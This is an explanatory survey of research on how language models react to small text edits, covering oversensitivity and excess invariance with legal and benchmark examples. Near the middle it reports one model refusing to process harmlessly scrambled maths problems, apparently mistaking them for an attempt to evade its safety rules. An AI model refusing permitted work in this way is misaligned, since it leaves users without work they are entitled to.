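# Teaching language models which small text edits change the meaning and which do not

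## Small edits and what makes one of them matter

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next. People use language models to read contracts, write software and look up what a statute requires. The text they enter often changes in small ways, as when a user mistypes a question or a lawyer replaces one verb in a clause with another. Some of these changes should not affect the model's answer and others should reverse it, although the two kinds may look much the same. Researchers have asked how often models get this wrong, in which direction they err, and whether training can correct the errors.

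A sentence in a supply contract reads "The Supplier shall deliver within 30 days of the order." A lawyer asked "is the Supplier obliged to deliver within 30 days?" would answer yes. The table lists five edits to the sentence and the right answer to the question after each one. The middle column gives the number of characters an editor must insert, delete or replace.

| Edit | Characters | Is the Supplier obliged to deliver within 30 days? |
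|---|---|---|
| "deliver" becomes "delvier" | 2 | Yes |
| "shall" becomes "must" | 5 | Yes, on the ordinary reading |
| "shall" becomes "may" | 4 | No |
| "30" becomes "300" | 1 | No |
| "Supplier" becomes "supplier" | 1 | It depends on the rest of the contract |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it matters. The largest of the five edits does not change the answer, but adding a single zero does, because a Supplier with 300 days has no duty to deliver by day 30.

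The verbs follow a drafting convention. Costa and Odeniyide (2016), in *Tips for Achieving Clarity in Contract Drafting*, a guide from Georgetown's law school, tell drafters to use "shall" for something a party has to do, and add that courts usually read "may" as giving permission unless the context indicates otherwise. Guides differ on "must". Adams Drafting's *MSCD5 Quick Reference for the Categories of Contract Language* (2023) puts it in sentences whose subject is not a party to the contract, such as an arbitrator. CALI's law-school lesson *Drafting Contracts Using 'Shall', 'May' and 'Must'* uses it for a condition precedent, an event that has to happen before somebody else's duty arises. Under CALI's convention, "The Supplier must deliver within 30 days" could mean that the buyer need not pay for late goods, but that lateness is not a breach. Few people would read the sentence that way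 on its own, so the answer is still yes, but it might be no in a contract that used "shall" for duties and "must" for conditions throughout.

Changes in capitalisation are harder still to judge. Contracts often define a term once and then capitalise it wherever the definition applies. *GB Building Solutions Ltd (in administration) v SFS Fire Services Ltd*, a 2017 English High Court case between a building firm and its subcontractor, depended partly on this habit. According to the law firm RPC, the contract defined "Practical Completion" as the issue of a certificate, but an important date depended on "practical completion" in lower case. GB argued that the lower-case phrase meant completion as a matter of fact, and SFS argued that the definition governed every use. The court held that the two did not mean the same, which left SFS open to a claim, as another law firm, Gowling WLG, reported.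 Adams Drafting's *Policing Your Defined Terms* describes a similar arbitration, in which "Obligations" meant an entity's bonds and the panel took "obligations" to cover any obligation, including tax debts. A lower-case "supplier" could likewise mean whichever firm in fact supplies the goods. If the contract doesn't define the term, capitalising it doesn't change the meaning.

### Notation and the two failures

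Let x be the original text and x′ the edited one. The model is a function f, so f(x) is its answer to x. For a language model, x is usually part of the prompt, which is all the text a user submits, including instructions. The oracle O determines the correct answer for a given text and task. It is a human judge in one experiment and a suite of software tests in another.

An edit is *label-preserving* when O(x′) = O(x) and *label-changing* when O(x′) ≠ O(x). The word "label" comes from research on classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. A model can then go wrong in two ways:

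- **Oversensitivity:** O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The correct answer stayed the same and the model's answer moved.
- **Excess invariance:** O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x). The correct answer moved and the model's answer stayed the same.

These definitions are close to those in *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), which adds two conditions. The edited text must come from a stated set of permitted edits, and the model must be right about the original, so that f(x) = O(x). Without the second condition, a model that wrongly answers no to the contract sentence and then yes after the typo would count as failing, because its answer changed although the meaning did not, even though the new answer is correct. With the condition, both kinds of failure are wrong answers about the edited text, f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

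When an edit changes the correct answer, a model can change its answer too and still be wrong. Suppose the question is "how many days does the Supplier have?" and the edit changes "30" to "300" in the text. A model that changes its answer from "30" to "3" has reacted to the edit but is still wrong. A model that was right before the edit is sure to be right after changing its answer only if there are just two possible answers, such as yes and no.

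Either failure is also easy to avoid by itself, even for a useless program. A program that answers yes to everything is never oversensitive, and one that changes its answer after every edit never shows excess invariance.

Chen and colleagues give examples of two opposite mistakes by the same model, BERT, an early language model from Google. It had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a particular task, to judge whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. BERT correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a second question about the main difference between digital and analog. When the researchers replaced "digital" with "digitized" in the first question, which kept its meaning, BERT stopped treating the pair as duplicates. When they replaced "difference" with "sameness", which changed the meaning, BERT still treated the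 pair as duplicates.

The literature also has other terms for all this, most of them built on "adversarial example", an input someone constructs to make a model err. Chen and colleagues call the first failure *fickle* and the second *obstinate*, to avoid the confusion around two older pairs of terms: *over-sensitive* and *over-stable*, and *sensitivity-based* (or perturbation-based) and *invariance-based*. Excess invariance is also called "undersensitivity".

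### The same edit under different tasks

The oracle takes a task as well as a text, which is easy to forget when the task stays fixed. An edit that matters for one task may not matter for another. For example, changing "30" to "300" doesn't matter if the question is who has to deliver.

If a programmer renames a variable from "total_price" to "q" everywhere it occurs, and "q" doesn't already mean something else, the program's output stays the same. But the old name may have been a colleague's best clue to what the program is for. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, made a similar change to programming exercises, replacing each descriptive function name with the neutral word "solved" and updating the references to it. The tests that check a finished program don't depend on a descriptive name, but the language models turned out to rely on it.

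Chen and colleagues sorted edits roughly by the words involved, treating swaps for synonyms as harmless and swaps for opposites as changes in meaning. They took synonyms from words with similar embeddings and opposites from WordNet, a database of word relations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or passage, and texts used in similar ways get similar lists. An attacker could swap any number of words for synonyms, but only one word for its opposite. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that swapping in a synonym can still change the meaning, as when "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind".

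Replacing a word with its opposite can also fail to change the label. Chen and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence "we should have some outdoor activities" follows from "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the speaker sound odd but leaves the label the same, because the invitation to go out is still there. If the task were to say what the speaker thinks of the weather, the same edit would reverse the answer. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out pairs labeled "neutral", where an opposite is unlikely to change the label, and by choosing tasks in which an opposite usually does.

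A general rule seems unlikely to separate the edits that change meaning from those that don't. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test items by hand. They observe that automating label-changing edits mostly requires a model that can already do the task. That seems right, because one can't know that "bad" leaves the inference intact without having drawn the inference.

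The best-known example involving punctuation is a lawsuit about overtime at a dairy. Maine's overtime law requires employers to pay one and a half times the regular rate for hours beyond 40 a week, with some exemptions. One covered the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution" of farm produce, meat, fish and perishable foods. Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy distributed perishable food but did not pack it. The company read "packing for shipment" and "distribution" as two separate exempt activities, which would mean the drivers had no right to overtime. The drivers read the whole phrase as one activity, packing, whether for shipment or for distribution.

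In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), Judge Barron of the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit wrote that a comma after "shipment" would have put the drivers clearly inside the exemption. Without it, there was evidence for both readings. Oakhurst argued that "or" normally introduces the last item of a list, and here it came before "distribution". It also cited the instruction in the state's drafting manual to omit the final comma. The drivers replied that every activity that was certainly exempt ended in "-ing", while "distribution" did not and so matched "shipment". They also cited the manual's warning to be careful when an item in a list has a modifier.

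The missing comma made the clause ambiguous, and Barron found that neither the wording nor the law's purpose and history settled its meaning. He therefore applied a Maine rule that courts should read unclear wage provisions generously, in line with their aim of protecting workers, and adopted the drivers' reading.

The appeals court reversed the judgment for the company and sent the case back to the lower court without awarding any money. The drivers had sought more than $10 million and settled for $5 million, the Associated Press (2018) reported, and a federal judge gave final approval that June, according to Lexis Legal News (2018). The current exemption, in the Maine Legislature's *Minimum wage; overtime rate*, separates the activities with semicolons and replaces "distribution" with "distributing".

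Adding that comma is a label-changing edit if the question is whether the drivers get overtime. For a worker who cans vegetables, it is label-preserving, because the exemption covers canning on either reading. A comma before the "or" would also change no one's rights in most other lists in Maine's statutes, including one that Oakhurst cited, "processing, canning or packing".

The case also shows that a test item's label can depend on the choice of oracle. A state court in 2002, and later a federal magistrate judge and a federal district judge, all read the exemption as Oakhurst did. Anyone who turned the clause into a test item in 2016 and took the answer from those rulings would have recorded the opposite label.

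### Edits of uncertain importance

The definitions above assume that O has an answer for both texts, but sometimes it does not, even when the text is famous and the readers are experts.

In 2007 a committee of the US federal courts rewrote the rules of civil procedure in plainer language. Among other changes, it replaced "shall" because, as it explained in U.S. Courts' *The Style Rules and Forms Recommended for Approval*, the word can mean "must", "may" or something else depending on context. Each time, the drafters chose the word they thought the context and settled interpretation required. They intended these edits to be label-preserving, with no change to any rule's meaning. Most of the swaps look safe. The clerk who "shall" sign a summons under the old Rule 4 "must" sign it under the new one, and the duty is the same.

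Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because there is no genuine dispute about any important fact. From 1938 the rule said that judgment "shall be rendered" once the conditions were met. The rules committee later changed "shall" to "should", believing that judges had limited discretion to refuse. Critics objected that a party who meets the conditions is entitled to judgment, so the right replacement was "must". The committee's notes to *Rule 56* quote two Supreme Court passages from 1986, one leaving judges room to refuse and the other treating judgment as mandatory. In 2010 the committee restored "shall" because any other word risked changing the standard.

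In *Must, Should, Shall*, Gensler (2010), a law professor who sat on the committee, recounts that the committee meant neither edit to change anything. He concludes that judges had exactly as much discretion after the second edit as before the first. The second edit did not settle how much discretion that was. Nobody could say for certain whether "should" preserved the answer to "may a judge refuse?", because the answer under the original wording, O(x), was in dispute before either edit.

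More often the doubt is about what the writer wanted. Ismailov and Asanova made such edits a separate category in their programming exercises, alongside gradual deletion of words and swaps such as "max" for "min". They replaced an ordinary noun with an obscure technical one and described the importance of the change as ambiguous. One exercise asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The edits changed "characters" to "graphemes", then "phonemes", then "morphemes". A phoneme is a unit of sound, and a program cannot simply read phonemes off a string. The user may want a different program, or may want the usual one and have chosen a grand word for it. Deleting enough words probably creates the same doubt. Losing a few may be only noise, but once most of an exercise is gone, there is no single correct program to write.

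When words are missing from a prompt, a model can ask for clarification instead of keeping or changing its answer. Ismailov and Asanova mention this as a proper reaction, but they gave it no credit in their scoring. They ran the code that each model returned and recorded whether it passed the tests for the original exercise.

Asking a clarifying question helps when someone has the missing fact. The buyer's lawyer can look up whether the contract defines "Supplier", and the user knows what "phonemes" was supposed to mean. In 2009 no one could have settled the meaning of Rule 56 by answering a question, so explaining both interpretations would have served a reader better. Questions also take up the user's time, and a model that asked what "delvier" meant would be oversensitive, because that edit doesn't change the meaning.

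## Oversensitivity: changing the answer when nothing has changed

Researchers usually measure oversensitivity by counting flips. A flip is a label-preserving edit that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, divide the number of flips by n, the number of pairs of original and edited texts:

flip rate = (pairs with f(x) = O(x) and f(x′) ≠ O(x′)) / n

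Other studies divide by the number of originals the model got right, or report only the fall in accuracy. These three measures can give very different results. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and after a harmless edit it gets 10 of those 60 wrong and 8 of the other 40 right. Its flip rate is 10% of all questions, or 17% of those it originally got right, but its accuracy falls by only 2 points because the newly right answers offset most of the newly wrong ones.

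### The smallest edits that flip an answer

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library from IBM Research that applies one small edit at a time. It lists twelve cases where an edit changed a model's answer on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Asked "Which of these objects is opaque?", a model chose a brick wall. When Tran doubled the space between some of the words, the model chose stained glass windows. Writing "off" for "of" in "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" changed the answer from wind to snow.

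A person barely notices a doubled space, but a language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list, often whole words or pieces of words. In one of Tran's examples, the extra spaces raised the number of tokens from 7 to 9. The answer can also flip when the number of tokens stays the same. In another question, replacing "of" with "off" flipped the answer but left the count at 20.

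Tran chose these twelve cases as illustrations and doesn't name the models behind them. On average, the same edits lowered accuracy only slightly. Over 1,172 questions, accuracy fell by 0.34 points with doubled spaces, 0.85 with confusions such as "off" for "of", and 2.30 with realistic typos. But the confusions changed around fifty answers on each model while leaving its accuracy nearly the same. The models also had no chance to reason, because Tran recorded which listed choice each one ranked highest instead of letting it write an answer.

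### Rewording whole questions

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on original and reworded versions of three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, SQuAD asks for answers contained in Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA asks for written answers about clinical cases. Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.3-70B did the rewording. It replaced words with synonyms in one version and changed the sentence structure in another, for example by turning active verbs into passive ones.

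Synonyms lowered scores more than rearranged syntax did. On MMLU, synonyms reduced accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and syntax changes reduced it by 1.64. The gap was narrower on SQuAD, where F1, a score for overlap with the correct words, fell by 3.38 and 2.72 points respectively, and on AMEGA, where scores fell by 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50. Synonyms also lowered the MMLU accuracy of models from 2025, by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini, 8.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.4 for Qwen3-235B.

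Larger models' scores fell less on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between model size and drop in score was 0.84. Part of that correlation may be an artefact, because the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored only 13.3% on the original MMLU questions and its score could not fall far.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models. For each type of edit, the paper reports the accuracy lost to the most damaging example, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Edits to single words, such as typos and deleted function words, lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The typos were dense, because each word had a 50% chance of receiving one. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which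 may have hurt it. Reasoning improved Claude's accuracy more than its stability. When Claude wrote out its steps, its average loss on the most damaging word edits fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variance in a model's correctness comes from wording. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. The total variance is the variance of pᵢ across questions plus the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The second term, which represents the effect of wording, made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because the models answered each version only once, this term also includes any variation that would have occurred with identical text. Its share can also be high when the model's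 answers rarely flip. If a model answered 98% of the versions of every question correctly, there would be no variance between questions, so all of the variance would be attributed to wording.

### What happens inside the network

Han and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where a harmless edit starts to matter. They used 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. They changed the characters' names in 341 problems and the way numbers were written in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars".

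| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number formats | Flips, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

The Mistral row needs some caution. Its 305 flips are 45.1% of all 677 pairs, so the model must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in the number group. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a later version of Mistral-7B solved only 39.7% of unedited GSM8K problems. The gap is large, though a different prompt might explain it.

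These models process text through about 30 layers, each of which updates a hidden state, a list of numbers, for every token. The logit lens converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. Han and colleagues used it to find the earliest layer at which the original and the edited problem led to different top predictions. In pairs that flipped, the predictions diverged earlier, at layer 9.1 on average in Mistral, compared with 11.6 in pairs that did not flip. The other two models showed the same pattern. The difference then tended to grow from layer to layer in flipped pairs and to stay small in the rest. Still, neither the layer of first difference nor the steadiness of the growth predicts flips well. The best result was 0.679, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

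They then tried to undo 60 flips in each model by activation patching. While the model worked on the edited problem, they replaced the hidden states of the differing tokens, one layer at a time, with those from the original problem. In Llama this restored the right answer in 43 of the 60, which suggests that the disturbance passes through a few identifiable places. It worked in 3 cases for Mistral and in none for Qwen, where the disturbance seems to spread more widely.

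Patching requires the original text, which a user who typed the edited version doesn't have. A more practical repair adds a fixed correction to the hidden states, equal to the average difference between the hidden states for original and edited problems. It fixed 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Han and colleagues conclude that flips are easier to repair where they are easier to locate, but this finding is tentative because it rests on only one model of each type.

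It is easier to see why typos would cause errors, because they break familiar words into unusual tokens. Zhu and colleagues changed one character in a tenth of the words in each question. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. Inserting "um" and "you know" lengthened the text but left its words intact, and accuracy barely changed, at 84.0%.

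In a further experiment on 100 problems per model, they restored two parts of the computation to their typo-free values: the embeddings of the damaged words, and attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the embeddings recovered 56% of the lost accuracy and restoring both parts recovered 71%. Restoring attention alone made accuracy worse, because the correct weights were then applied to the wrong tokens. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were too uncertain to show whether restoring both parts helped.

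### Renamed variables in advanced mathematics

School arithmetic is easy for current models, so Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, dating from 1938 to 2024. They made five variants of each problem. Four are *surface* variants, which change only the variable names. A volume V might get a helpful name, an unrelated one such as "calendar", a misleading one such as "surfacearea", or a meaningless string such as "mnbvcxza".

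The fifth, a *kernel* variant, changes the problem but keeps the outline of the proof. In one original problem, the solver must find the best proportions of a buoy with two conical ends. The kernel variant has a single cone, so the equations and the answer differ, but the solver still eliminates a variable, differentiates and checks the endpoints. Because kernel variants change the correct answer, only the surface variants can reveal oversensitivity.

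The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of the 18 models, all released in 2025.

| Model | Original | Helpful names | Meaningless names | Kernel variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 13.8 |

Flips were much more common than these losses suggest. The median model failed 40% of the problems it had solved in their original form under renaming, and 70% in the kernel variant. Some of those failures are ordinary variation between runs. When Hao and colleagues gave four models the same renamed problems again, with no help, about a quarter of the failures disappeared.

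They used those retries as the baseline for an experiment on what would help a model solve a problem it had failed. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received problems they had failed, along with the opening of an expert's solution, cut off at the first equation and before any hint of the answer. On the renamed problems, adding the opening raised the success rate from between 23% and 27% to between 35% and 44%, depending on the type of name. On the kernel variants, the rate rose from 16% to 23%, which could be chance.

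Hao and colleagues attribute the contrast to different causes of failure. A model that fails on a renamed problem has strayed from a solution it can produce, and the expert's opening commits it to a workable set-up, such as a coordinate system or a general form for the answer. On a kernel variant, the model fails to transfer the proof's plan to the new setting, and an opening supplies only the start of that plan.

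The evidence for this is mixed. The opening of the model's own earlier solution, with the variables renamed to match, rescued 123 of 409 failures on renamed problems, while the expert's opening rescued 162. The model's own opening was not clearly better than no help. If the new names had only disrupted reasoning the model could otherwise do, its own opening should have helped, so the expert's opening may have worked because it was a good hint. The kernel comparison was also small. On kernel problems, the expert's opening turned 15 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, compared with 90 and 28 on renamed problems. These ratios are not very different, which suggests that the expert's opening rescues kernel failures less often rather than not at all.

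Some kernel variants are also harder than their originals. A language model that compared each pair without seeing any results rated 487 of the 1,051 variants as harder. On the 537 it rated equally difficult, the average loss was 3.4 points, not far above the 2.0 points for the most damaging kind of renaming on the same problems.

### Whether the harmless edits are harmless

Some of these errors may not be the models' fault because, as Chen and colleagues conceded, a synonym can change the meaning. The rewrites in Kostić and colleagues' study show how easily this happens. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", is the name of Maslow's theory. The rewrite changes it to "Ladder of necessities" and changes "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit".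 Llama-3.3-70B wrote these versions despite instructions to keep technical terms, and the study reports no human check.

Two patterns suggest that damaged questions account for a good part of the 7.72 points. First, the eleven models that scored above 75% on the original MMLU all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. Losses of this size would be expected if roughly a tenth of the rewrites had become unanswerable, though a weakness common to all the models would look the same. Second, Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU with the synonyms it had written, but an average of only 0.9 points across six benchmarks with the GPT-4o paraphrases in Romanou and colleagues. The model was the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the rewrites and the choice of questions.

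Romanou and colleagues checked their edits more carefully. They counted an edit as harmless if the question kept the same correct answer and the information needed to find it. GPT-5 judged 100 examples of each risky kind of edit per benchmark, and three experts judged 35. The researchers report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

That figure may be too favorable. The experts' raw agreement was 0.892, and whenever two of them disagreed, one thought the edit had done damage. They also saw the original beside the edited version, which makes a garbled word much easier to read. A stricter check would be to give people only the edited question and see whether they could answer it.

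Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to confirm that each of the twelve edited questions kept its meaning. This check is imperfect because a language model may miss a change that matters or flag one that doesn't, which are the two failures under study. The problem hardly matters for a doubled space, which obviously leaves the question the same.

Some edits preserve meaning so clearly that no one needs to check them. Renaming every variable consistently cannot change the answer to a mathematics problem, so the losses on the surface variants in Hao and colleagues are harder to attribute to a change in meaning. These losses reach about 5 points for the models in the table and are mostly smaller than the losses from synonyms on MMLU. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 58.8% to 47.1% when the variables had meaningless names, but it was tested on only 85 problems. Replacing "$5" with "5 dollars" is similarly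 safe, but it flipped many answers in the small models that Han and colleagues tested.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) went further and used a program to confirm that each edit was reversible. It made drastic edits, such as reversing the letters of every word or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and explained the rule in the prompt. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average across 13 such edits and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while the open-weight Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly by refusing to process the scrambled text, perhaps because it misclassified the text as an attempt to get around its safety rules.

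GPT-5.4 did worse with ordinary typos. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, neighbouring-key typos in a tenth of the words lowered its accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning switched on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Typos may be harder than reversed words because they can lose information, which reversal does not. Numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K, and a typo that turned "48" into "58" would change the problem and its correct answer. The prompt also told GPT-5.4 how to undo the reversal, but with typos it had to work out what the user had meant to write.

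## Excess invariance: keeping the answer when the meaning has changed

After a label-changing edit, a model can keep its old answer, which is excess invariance, or switch to a different wrong answer. Many experiments can't identify both errors. Some check only whether the answer changes, so they count a correct new answer and a wrong one the same way. Others check only whether the new answer is correct, so they count an arithmetic mistake the same as excess invariance.

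### Early studies

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to each SQuAD passage that shared words with the question but did not answer it. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" according to the added sentence. The average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang called the weakness *overstability* because the models treated an altered sentence as if it still matched the question. At the level of the whole passage, though, it is oversensitivity, because the model's answer changed when the correct answer did not.

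Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, negated the main verb in messages to a model that wrote technical-support replies. The new replies matched the reference replies to the original messages about as well as before, with an F1 for technical verbs of 6.06, compared with 5.94 before the change. Both scores are low, so few replies matched even without the negation. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, altered questions so that a passage no longer answered them, and searched for cases where a model gave its old answer with even more confidence. Researchers have since looked for the same failure with amended tax rules and with code before and after a security fix. Some suspect that training models to ignore harmless edits makes this failure worse.

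### Programming exercises with altered words

Ismailov and Asanova removed the worked examples from 50 programming exercises taken from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They then deleted words, made nouns obscure, or replaced key words such as "max" with their opposites. They applied each kind of edit in a separate series of up to ten cumulative steps. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced 11,853 outputs. Ismailov and Asanova ran every program on the original tests, so a program that passes still solves the original exercise.

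| Edit | Passed the old tests, function name shown | Passed the old tests, function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Noun made obscure | 56% | 46% |
| Pivotal word flipped | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models are too robust to missing words and not sensitive enough to changed ones, since only 54% of programs departed from the old solution after a flip. The figures for prompts that showed the name come only from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save money, they ran the three reasoning models only with hidden names, and never on deleted words.

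The paper gives 85% as the pass rate after 90% of the prompt had been deleted, but the 90% figure is doubtful. According to the method section, each step deleted a tenth of the remaining words and word pieces, so ten steps would leave about 35% of the text (0.9¹⁰), not 10%.

A model that passes with so little text has not necessarily made a mistake. It can infer most of what the program has to do from a function name like "countSegments", and it had to reply with code, so a guess based on the name was probably the most useful reply. Shortened problems that lack such a name are much harder. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base solved 70% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of math problems from American school competitions, but only 11% when it saw just the first 40% of each problem. The comparison is rough, because cutting off the end of a problem often removes the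 question.

Nobody wrote tests for the new exercises that the flips created, so a program that fails the old tests may solve the new exercise or may contain a bug. The models failed about 8% to 15% of the exercises before any edit. If those failures would have happened anyway, the flips changed the outcome for 46% to 50% of the programs that would otherwise have passed, somewhat less than 54%.

The average also combines exercises with anywhere from one to ten altered words. By the tenth step, pass rates had dropped below 30% for most of the models that don't reason at length, so their response to a single flip was probably weaker than the average suggests. Both corrections make the models look less sensitive to the edits than the average does.

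Other problems with the design make the tested models look less attentive than they were. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flips and was told to change one word so that the old solution would no longer pass, but Ismailov and Asanova did not check that each flip had this effect. If a flip turned "a sorted list" into "an unsorted list", a program that never relied on the order would be correct for both versions. The function name could also contradict the edit. When a prompt asks for the smallest profit from a function called "maxProfit", a reader can't tell which of the two is the mistake.

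Hiding the name lowered the pass rate after flips by 12 points, which Ismailov and Asanova interpret as the models adapting more readily. But hiding the name also lowered the pass rate by 20 points in the deletion series, where the models had no new exercise to adapt to. Some of the 12-point drop may therefore come from the information lost with the name.

Reasoning did not clearly help. With the name hidden, reasoning models passed the old tests 1.6 points more often than the others after flips, a difference that could be chance, and 4 points more often after a noun became obscure. Their explanations changed more than their code did. In the obscure-noun series, more than half of the explanations that differed noticeably from the original wording still accompanied a program that passed the old tests. The right program is uncertain in that series, but the result suggests that a model's explanation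 is poor evidence that the model has adapted its solution.

### Remembered methods in mathematics

When a mathematics problem is altered, an expert can work out the new answer in advance. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. They wrote two versions of each problem, one with a simple edit that leaves the old method working and one with a hard edit that doesn't. Both edits change the correct answer while altering as little of the text as possible. A second annotator checked every new answer.

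The last column of the table counts the wrong answers on the hard versions that matched the correct answer to the original problem.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Hard-edit errors that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
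| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. Some of that loss comes from the added difficulty of the problems rather than from inattention. The annotators raised the degree of polynomials, for example, or made numbers too large for trial and error, so even a model that read every word correctly would have made more mistakes.

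The models rarely showed excess invariance in the strict sense of giving the old answer to the new problem. This happened on 2% to 6% of the 279 hard versions, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues were more concerned with a looser kind, in which the model reuses the old method or an old assumption but may reach a different answer.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 choices for the second presenter and 2 ways to arrange the neighbours, out of 720 ordered selections, so the answer is 1/36. Claude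 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that the three must sit consecutively, but it ignored the order and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it was right half the time, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

In another problem, o1-mini sometimes adjusted to one edit but not the other. The original task is to find all integers n that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest such integer, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but then listed both solutions, 10 and 13, as the old wording would have required.

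Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that such carry-over caused 40% of the errors by o1-mini and 25% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They looked at problems where the model failed the hard version but had solved the original or the simple one. For o1-mini, 40% of its 56 such problems is about 22, or 8 points of accuracy, which would be half of its 16-point loss. This estimate is very loose, because 8 cases out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere between about 20% and 64%. Judging the cause of an error is also partly a matter of opinion, and they note that carry-over often occurred alongside other mistakes.

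They also tried putting the original problem and its solution into the prompt as an example. If models follow familiar methods too readily, the example should mislead them on the hard version. For o1-mini, 24 wrong answers became right and 24 right answers became wrong, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 57 and 27. Huang and colleagues take the newly wrong answers as evidence of a misleading effect, but running the same prompt twice would also have turned some right answers wrong. A comparison with unrelated examples is more informative. On the hard versions, all but one of the models tested did better with the original problem as the example than with a random one from the same subject, so the familiar solution usually helped more than it hurt. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 43.0% with the original and 37.3% with a random problem.

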